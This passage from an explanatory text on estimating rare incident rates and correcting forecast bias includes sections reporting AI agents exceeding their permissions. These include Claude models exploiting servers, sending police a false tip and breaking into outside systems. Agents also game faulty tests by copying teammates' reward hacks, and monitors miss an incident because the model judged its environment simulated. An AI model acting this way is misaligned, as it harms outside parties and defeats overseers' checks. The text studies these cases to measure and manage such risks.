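Overdispersion greatly weakens the case for a flaw. Five incidents are 33 times as probable with a tripled rate as with the old one if the rate is fixed, but only 3.8 times as probable if the rate varies exponentially around its mean and that mean triples. Under the exponential model with the old mean of one and independent quarters, the best estimate of λ for the bad quarter is 3, but the forecast for the next quarter is still 1. The probability of at least five incidents in each of two consecutive quarters would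 be only about 0.1%, so a second bad quarter would be much stronger evidence of a lasting flaw.

A trial with no incidents is also weaker evidence of a low long-run rate when the rate varies between regimes. If all 3,000 trial requests came from one regime, the chance of seeing no incidents is 1/(1 + μ), where μ is the number of incidents expected in the trial at the long-run average rate. This chance falls to 5% only when μ reaches 19, so the 95% upper bound on the long-run rate is 19/3,000, or 0.63%. Spreading the requests evenly over four independent regimes lowers the bound to 0.15%.

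### Incidents that occur and incidents that people find

The number of recorded incidents, like the number of user complaints, depends on how the agent behaves, how much people use it, and what share of incidents they find and report. That share can rise with publicity, as it does for reports of health problems after vaccination, or when reviewers search harder.

Suppose the agent handles 100,000 requests a month and causes 40 incidents every month. In May, staff read a random 10% of the logs and recognize every incident in them, which gives four on average. In June they read 20% and find eight. The count has doubled although the agent behaves exactly as before. Dividing by the number of logs read corrects for the larger sample and gives 4 incidents per 10,000 logs in both months.

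That correction works only if staff choose the logs at random. Suppose software ranks the logs by how suspicious they look. The top 10,000 contain 30 of the 40 incidents, and the next 10,000 contain five. Reading 20,000 logs instead of 10,000 then raises the count from 30 to 35 but lowers the rate per log read from 0.3% to 0.175%. To compare the months fairly, the company can apply the same search to both. It can also plant known incidents in the logs and measure what share its staff find.

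Delays in finding incidents can make an agent appear to improve. Suppose eight incidents occur every month, and a company's staff find two of them in the same month and two more in each of the next three. At the end of April, the company has recorded eight incidents for January, six for February, four for March and two for April. It should compare months after allowing the same amount of time to find each month's incidents, for example by counting only those found in the month they occurred.

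The count also depends on how the company defines an incident. If the company starts including accounts that the agent tried to close but couldn't, the count will rise without any change in behavior. More detailed logs can have the same effect by recording attempts that earlier logs left out.

### Anthropic's reports on Claude

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes examples of Claude acting in ways the company did not intend. It groups them into four categories:

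- running commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a token or fee that restricted access to data
- using URL-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages

Some cases involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases identified so far had "minimal real-world impact".

Rare misbehavior can go unnoticed for months. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions prohibited actions such as creating accounts and making purchases, but not submitting forms. On July 18, the model sent the police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on September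 28, and told the police on October 7 or 8. A count of July's incidents made at the end of August would have missed it. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, mentions a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

Examples like these show that a behavior can happen and give a minimum number of cases, but they don't show how often Claude misbehaves. Estimating the rate of false form submissions would require knowing how many runs Claude reached such a form in, and what share of those runs someone checked. The examples also can't show that Claude's behavior was getting worse, because Anthropic had been searching harder since July.

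Anthropic gave more detail about its searches for a more severe kind of incident, in which Claude gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The search began after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In September Anthropic explained that this search had relied on an AI agent and had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

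The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This scan found the four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. That is only modest evidence that the scan was thorough, because a method that finds 47% of incidents would still find all four known ones 5% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because the engineers already knew what those four looked like.

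Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. Neither figure is the chance that Claude attacks a real system when it has the opportunity. All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner, in which a setup error had connected Claude to the internet. The number of runs with that error would be a more relevant denominator. The four incidents comprised seven runs, but four of those runs repeated one test and attacked the same target, so the seven are not independent.

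The rate was far higher in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model, Claude Mythos 5, ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. The model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs (21%). If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be 11% to 35%. This rate applies only to one model under those conditions, and AISI's category of "unsanctioned" actions may be broader than the break-ins in the other reports.

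Researchers can also recreate a rare situation to learn how a model behaves in it. In a simulated copy of one incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The overall rate of incidents is the frequency of such situations times the rate of harm within them, and the simulation estimates only the rate of harm. Researchers can even estimate a probability from a single incident by restarting the model from points in the transcript. One research model had stopped its attack after realizing that its target was real, but it continued in most of the restarted runs, so its stopping may have been luck.

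Anthropic's precautions will affect later counts. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. The classifier could raise the number of recorded attempts while lowering the number of completed incidents. In October the company also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. Incidents on real websites should fall after that date even if Claude's tendencies stay the same.

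Monitors may also be least likely to catch the worst behavior. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and these monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that concerned the company most. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to treat the harm as not real.

### When agents copy each other

When agents work together, one agent's misbehavior can lead others to misbehave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they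 couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

With the model used in most experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labeled as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A company that tested its agents one at a time would badly underestimate cheating in teams where agents see an accepted cheat, even though the model is the same.

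Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 trials with an accepted cheat in view. If the trials were independent, the upper bound on its cheating rate would be 3.5%. Most of the experiments used 14 problems with six repeats each. If that was the design here and the model's behavior depended entirely on the problem, there would be only 14 independent observations and the bound would be 19%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest, which left 191 whose behavior could vary. Every agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbors, with no labels showing which code had been accepted. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

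Part of that gap may come from circumstances the agents shared. In later rounds, agents had more cheating neighbors but also more chances to have seen honest programs fail. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%. The experiments that varied only what agents saw are better evidence that agents copy each other.

Because one agent's choice affects its neighbors, 256 linked agents provide much less information than 256 separate trials. Suppose that a cheat spreads to every agent in 30% of networks and dies out at once in the others. The average rate of cheating is 30%, but someone who observes a single network has a 70% chance of seeing none. If they see none, treating the 256 agents as independent would give an upper bound of 1.2%, far below the true average.

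Vaid's comparison of two network layouts has this problem. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with randomly placed links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbors were also linked to each other. Vaid's counts imply two networks of each kind, with 382 agents in total per layout. Treating the agents as independent would give a p-value of about 0.02, but an exact test that counts each network once could not give one below 0.33, however large the difference. Vaid notes that the design had little power for this comparison.

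Finding no cheating in a sample can be misleading. In the same experiment, agents working on a second programming problem never cheated in 3,055 observations. The usual upper bound on the cheating rate would be about 0.1%, yet the rate on the first problem had reached 30%. The observations also came from only about 764 agents, each counted in four rounds, and all working on one problem.

If incidents can trigger others, an analyst should count how many began independently. When each incident triggers 0.8 more on average, one original incident leads to an average total of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, including itself. The grid company's five incidents might then be one original and four that followed from it, which would be unremarkable if the company expected one original incident per quarter.

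Changes in the detector could also distort the count. In Vaid's first experiment, 78% of the submissions flagged by the software were real cheats, and after a revision at least 99.4% were. Language models that did not know the experimental condition checked every flagged submission, so the false flags did not enter the results. Without that check, the first version's count would have been 28% higher than the number of real cheats it caught, and the drop in false flags after the revision could have been mistaken for an improvement in the agents' behavior.

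### Forecasting rare behavior from small tests

A record with no incidents doesn't show how close the model came to causing one. In a single trial, a request with a 1-in-100 chance of a harmful answer will usually get a harmless one, as will a request with a 1-in-a-billion chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure that chance, which they call the request's elicitation probability. They can often calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to words, without sampling millions of answers.

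The method then extrapolates from the riskiest requests in the test. The researchers convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(share of requests with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

Suppose the riskiest 1% of requests each have at least a 1-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the behavior, and the riskiest 0.1% at least a 1-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. The line implies that it shrinks by another third each time the group becomes ten times smaller. The riskiest 0.01% would then have at least a 1-in-460 chance, and the riskiest 0.001% at least a 1-in-60 chance. About one in 100,000 requests should be that risky, so a test of 1,000 requests would probably contain none.

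Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In a broader set of tests, they forecast the elicitation probability of the riskiest request. These forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

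Forecasts in the broader tests were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% figure describes the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. The method fits its line to only ten of the requests in the test, so it is sensitive to which requests the test happens to include.

The measured accuracy also applies only within one regime. The same model generated the test requests and the simulated deployment requests from the same instructions, and the method assumes the two sets are alike. Jones and colleagues note that data from a trial release can reduce the difference between testing and deployment, but not differences that arise over time. Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real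 and had no permitted solution, so it had no such cases from which to extrapolate.

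## What should be done while the data cannot decide?

The grid company has to buy electricity for next summer before it knows why its model overpredicted last winter. It can leave the model alone, correct it provisionally, or pay for more evidence first. The best choice depends on how likely the error is to return and on what each mistake would cost.

### An expected-loss calculation

Suppose that before release the company saw a 20% chance of a persistent bias of 5%, a 20% chance of a 5% flaw that appears only in winter, and a 60% chance of neither. Suppose the first winter's errors then averaged 5%. If seasons differ by 4 points, as assumed earlier, that result is 2.1 times as probable under either flaw as under a sound model. By Bayes's rule, the probability of each flaw rises to roughly 30%, and the probability that the model is sound and the errors were a one-off effect falls to roughly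 40%.

The probability that a flaw will affect next summer is 30%, because only a persistent bias would matter then. For next winter it is 60%, because either flaw would matter.

Suppose a season of 5% overprediction wastes €2 million, while a season of 5% underprediction costs €6 million because the company has to buy the shortfall at short notice. The company can also run a test before the season for €0.4 million. The test is right 80% of the time, and the company acts on its result. The table shows losses in millions of euros.

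| Action | Loss if flawed | Loss if sound | Expected loss at 30% | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| Lower forecasts by 5% | 0 | 6 | 4.20 | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| Test first | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.36 | 1.12 | 0.88 |

If p is the probability of a flaw, leaving the model alone costs 2p on average and correcting it costs 6(1 − p). These are equal when p is 75%. With the test available, the company should leave the model alone below 57%, test between 57% and 85%, and correct above 85%. It should therefore do nothing about next summer and run the test before next winter, though the test saves only €80,000. If the test were right only 70% of the time, it would be worth running only between 69% and 79%.

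These thresholds are useful only if p allows for the regime effect. If the company had treated its 150 days as independent, it would have put the probability of a flaw next winter at nearly 100% and lowered its forecasts at once.

### Correcting with a decaying average

The company can also let recent errors set the size of the correction. After each day's outcome, it updates a running estimate of the bias,

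B(t) = (1 − w)B(t − 1) + w × error(t)

and subtracts B from the next forecast. The weight w controls how quickly the estimate responds. At 2%, an error's influence halves every 34 days, and at 10% it halves about every 7 days. The errors must come from the original forecasts. If the company used the corrected ones, B would settle at only half the bias.

Suppose the model suddenly starts to overpredict by 5 points, and B starts at zero. The shift either lasts or ends after 90 days.

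| Points of error, unless stated | w = 2% | w = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Overprediction remaining after 30 days | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Days until a permanent shift leaves less than 1 point | 80 | 16 |
| Underprediction just after a 90-day shift ends | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Underprediction 30 days after it ends | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Average underprediction over the 90 days after it ends | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Typical random error in the correction | 0.8 | 1.8 |

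Both weights add error when the regime ends, because by then B has absorbed most or all of the regime effect. A fixed 5-point correction would be worse because it would not fade.

The larger weight recovers faster in both cases, but it also follows noise. If the daily errors are independent, the variance of B is w/(2 − w) times their variance. When the daily errors have a standard deviation of 8 points, a 10% weight gives the correction a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, even when the model is unbiased.

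### What weather forecasters found

US forecasters have used the decaying average on live forecasts since 2006. *Bias Correction for Global Ensemble Forecast* (Cui, Toth and colleagues, 2012) describes how it corrects 35 variables in ensemble forecasts, which combine many runs of a model. The correction improved the US ensemble's probability forecasts on every measure up to five days ahead.

*The Trade-off in Bias Correction between Using the Latest Analysis/Modeling System*, an earlier paper by the same group, compared weights of 1%, 2% and 10%. The 2% weight worked best for most regions and seasons. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2007), in *Implementation of bias correction scheme on KMA's operational global ensemble prediction system*, reached the same conclusion for South Korea's forecasts. But in the earlier US trial, which measured the height of a pressure level in the atmosphere, the correction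 reduced forecast errors in the first week and increased them in the second.

The season also matters. Guan, Zhu and Cui (2014), in *Recent Development to Improve NAEFS SPP*, examined 2010 temperature forecasts for the Northern Hemisphere, which were too cold in January and February and too warm by April. In April the 2% correction still relied largely on errors from the cold months, so it raised forecasts that were already too warm. At long lead times in spring and autumn, the corrected forecasts were worse than the originals. The same happened in 2009, which suggests that the method treated a conditional bias as persistent.

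A larger weight doesn't reliably solve this. Guan and colleagues found that a 10% weight did slightly better than 2% in early 2010, but Zhu reports that over a longer period a 10% weight made temperature forecasts worse after day 7. In *Comparing and Combining Deterministic Surface Temperature Postprocessing Methods over the United States*, Hamill (2021) explains that random errors are smaller at short range, so a few recent errors are enough to estimate the bias, while longer forecasts need a longer average. Up to five days ahead, the choice of weight made only a small difference to accuracy, but correcting the bias made a three-day forecast nearly as accurate as an uncorrected one-day forecast.

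In *Determining an Optimal Decay Factor for Bias-Correcting MOS Temperature and Dewpoint Forecasts*, Glahn (2014) describes a correction that came too late. In early October 2011, forecasts for Appleton, Minnesota, were too cold for several days. With a 10% weight, the correction peaked at 2.5°F, after the run of cold forecasts had ended. Across the country, weights of 7.5% and 10% reduced the average bias but increased the typical size of errors in cool-season forecasts more than six days ahead. Glahn recommends a weight between 2.5% and 5%.

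Forecasters can sometimes tell when a regime is about to end. A training module from UCAR, a US consortium for atmospheric research, gives the example of unusually persistent snow that melts in a warm spell. Corrected forecasts will then do worse than the originals until the average of past errors includes enough errors from the new conditions. A forecaster who knows that the snow has gone can switch the correction off. The possible gain from correction is also limited, because bias usually makes up only 10 to 20% of total error, according to an estimate in UCAR's *Bias Correction in Ensembles*.

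### A full or a shrunken correction

A company that corrects for a season's whole average error assumes that none of it came from the regime. The shrinkage formula given earlier removes only the part likely to persist. In the example used there, seasons differed by 2 points, the prior for the bias had a standard deviation of 1 point, and the observed average error was 2 points. The next table shows the typical (root-mean-square) size of the following season's average error, in points.

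| Record | No correction | Full correction | Shrunken correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One season of 400 forecasts | 2.23 | 2.73 | 2.19 |
| Four seasons of 100 | 2.31 | 2.41 | 2.13 |
| Sixteen seasons of 100 | 2.56 | 2.11 | 2.06 |

A full correction is clearly worse than none after one season and still slightly worse after four. It becomes better only when the shrinkage factor exceeds one half, which happens when the prior variance is larger than the squared standard error. The same caution applies to hurricanes, because removing the whole eastward track bias of 2025 from later forecasts would assume that a single season's error will return.

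The shrunken correction is never the worst option in the table, but after one season it barely improves on doing nothing. Its advantage also depends on costs that rise faster than the error, as when a company uses up its cheap reserves and has to buy expensive ones. In the expected-loss example, costs are proportional to the error and the bias is either 5% or zero. At a 60% probability of a flaw, halving the correction then costs €1.8 million on average, compared with €1.2 million for leaving the model alone.

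### Which evidence to buy first

At a 60% probability of a flaw, the best action without a test costs €1.2 million on average, so even a perfect test is worth at most that much. The company has four main ways to learn more, listed from most to least useful relative to their cost.

| Test | Time needed | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Replay archived seasons | Days or weeks | A persistent bias, if old summers show no overprediction; either flaw, if old winters show none; a one-off effect, if many old winters show it |
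| Run old and new versions together | One season or less | A season that affected both versions equally, if only the new one overpredicts; a flaw found only in the new version, if both do |
| Test an unobserved regime | Until summer, or sooner in another region | A persistent bias, if there is no overprediction |
| Wait for the regime to return | A year | A one-off effect, if the overprediction returns; either flaw, if it doesn't |

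The main advantage of replaying archived cases is that they cover many regimes. If next summer's errors averaged zero, the probability of a persistent bias would fall only from 30% to 17%, because that summer would have its own regime effect. Ten archived summers averaging zero would lower it to well below 0.1%, if they were independent and still represented current conditions.

Guan and colleagues solved most of the problem they found in spring and autumn by using replays, which are runs of the same weather model on past years. They averaged the replays' errors at the same time of year and used those averages to correct the 2010 forecasts, which removed nearly all the bias in every season. Ten years of replays worked about as well as 25, and replaying one day a week worked about as well as replaying every day. Weekly replays would be expected to work this well if neighboring days mostly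 share the same errors.

They also combined both sources of evidence:

correction = r² × recent average error + (1 − r²) × archived average error

Here r is the correlation between past forecasts and outcomes. This correlation falls as forecasts reach further ahead, so short forecasts rely mainly on recent errors and long ones mainly on archived errors. According to NOAA (2023), the live system now uses both.

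Archived cases can mislead if the world has since changed. A French demand model tuned to 2014–2017, for example, could do well on old data and still have a lasting error today. Archived cases can also mislead if the model was trained on them. Landsberg (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, reports that AI weather and climate models predict northern winter land temperatures like those of 15 to 20 years earlier. Testing such a model on its training years could hide that bias.

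Changes in the input data can alter a model's errors even if the model stays the same. *Changes in the Systematic Errors of Global Reforecasts* (Hamill, 2017) examines an archive made with one fixed version of a US weather model. From 2011, forecasters changed the system that supplied the model's starting conditions. Before the change, one measure of the energy available for thunderstorms in the central United States in spring was below 800 joules per kilogram in 80% of cases. Afterwards, 80% of cases were below about 2,100. One-day forecasts showed much of this difference, but five-day forecasts were similar before and after, and rainfall forecasts showed no obvious change. An archive can therefore be misleading for one variable or lead time and still be useful for another.

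In a 2021 comparison, Hamill found a smaller problem of this kind. Corrections based on 2000–2018 left forecasts slightly too warm in 2019, while the decaying average had the smallest bias. But two of the archive-based methods had smaller total errors beyond one day ahead, and the most accurate method used both recent errors and the archive.

Running the old and new models together exposes both to the same weather and prices, so much of the regime effect cancels when the company compares them. If each model's seasonal error has a standard deviation of 2 points and the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only about 0.9 points. One season can then provide good evidence that the new model runs higher than the old one. But it can't show whether the difference will continue in other seasons, and the comparison can't reveal a flaw that both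 models share.

**New and returning regimes.** An unobserved regime can be a region as well as a season. The company could run the model in a region that had no energy-saving campaign last winter, without acting on its forecasts. Overprediction there would be evidence against the campaign as the cause, though customers in that region may differ in other ways. Waiting for another winter requires the least work, but if the company leaves the model unchanged in the meantime, its expected losses are €0.6 million in the summer and €1.2 million in the winter. One more winter may still not settle the question.

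### Acting before confirmation

The case for acting early is strongest when a flaw could do severe or irreversible harm and the response is easy to undo. The AI agent that might close customers' accounts without permission is an example. If staff approval of every closure would cost €20,000 a month and prevent the harm, and a flaw would cost €1 million a month, approval is worthwhile when the probability of a flaw exceeds 2%. A single unexplained closure could therefore justify it. The company can drop the approval step later, but later evidence won't help customers whose records are already gone. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it reversed a server change on Sonnet 4, although it had not reproduced the fault on that model.

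A precaution can also prevent the company from collecting the evidence needed to lift it. If the company bars the agent from closing accounts, it won't learn whether the agent would have closed them wrongly. If staff must instead approve each closure, they can record every one the agent attempts. The company should likewise keep recording the demand model's original forecasts after it starts correcting them.

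Acting early is harder to justify when the response itself causes harm. If US agencies had withdrawn Pfizer's booster because of the 2022–23 stroke signal, older people would have lost its protection over a risk that later studies have not confirmed. For the grid company, a needless correction costs three times as much as a season of uncorrected bias.

Frequent false alarms also give people good reason to ignore warnings. Suppose 10 of 100 demand models have a 5% bias, and seasons differ by 4 points. After one winter, a test that ignores the regime effect would detect about nine of the ten biased models, but it would also flag about 68 of the 90 unbiased ones, so only about one alarm in nine would be real. A test at the 5% level that allows for the regime effect would give about seven alarms, two of them real, and miss the other eight biased models. A weak signal from either test can justify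 a step that takes little effort, such as a replay, but a correction or public warning should wait for stronger evidence.

### What to fix in advance

People who choose the rules after seeing the errors can make almost any record look like a flaw or like bad luck. The company should therefore write down five things before release:

- **Regimes.** It should define them by the calendar, prices or other outside data, and state what counts as a separate visit to the same regime.
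- **Baseline.** It should state the expected error in each season, where that figure came from, and how much seasons usually differ. It should also say how long errors must lean one way to count as a bias. Glahn notes that most writers on the subject never specify this.
- **Tolerance.** It should choose the smallest error worth correcting, based on cost. A persistent error of half a percent may be real but too cheap to matter.
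- **Response.** It should decide which results lead to a test, a correction or a restriction, and who has the authority to act. It should also limit how far one observation can move an automatic correction. Glahn capped the error that could enter the average at 20°F for one-day forecasts, in case an observation was wrong.
- **Review date.** It should review any provisional measure at the end of the next season and whenever the model or its data change. Hamill warned in 2017 that an upgrade can slightly improve a model's accuracy but change its bias, which may make the corrected forecasts worse.

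The company also needs a default in case the review is late or inconclusive. A demand correction should lapse, because the company loses more from a needless correction than from a missed one. Staff approval for account closures should continue until someone has evidence that removing it is safe.
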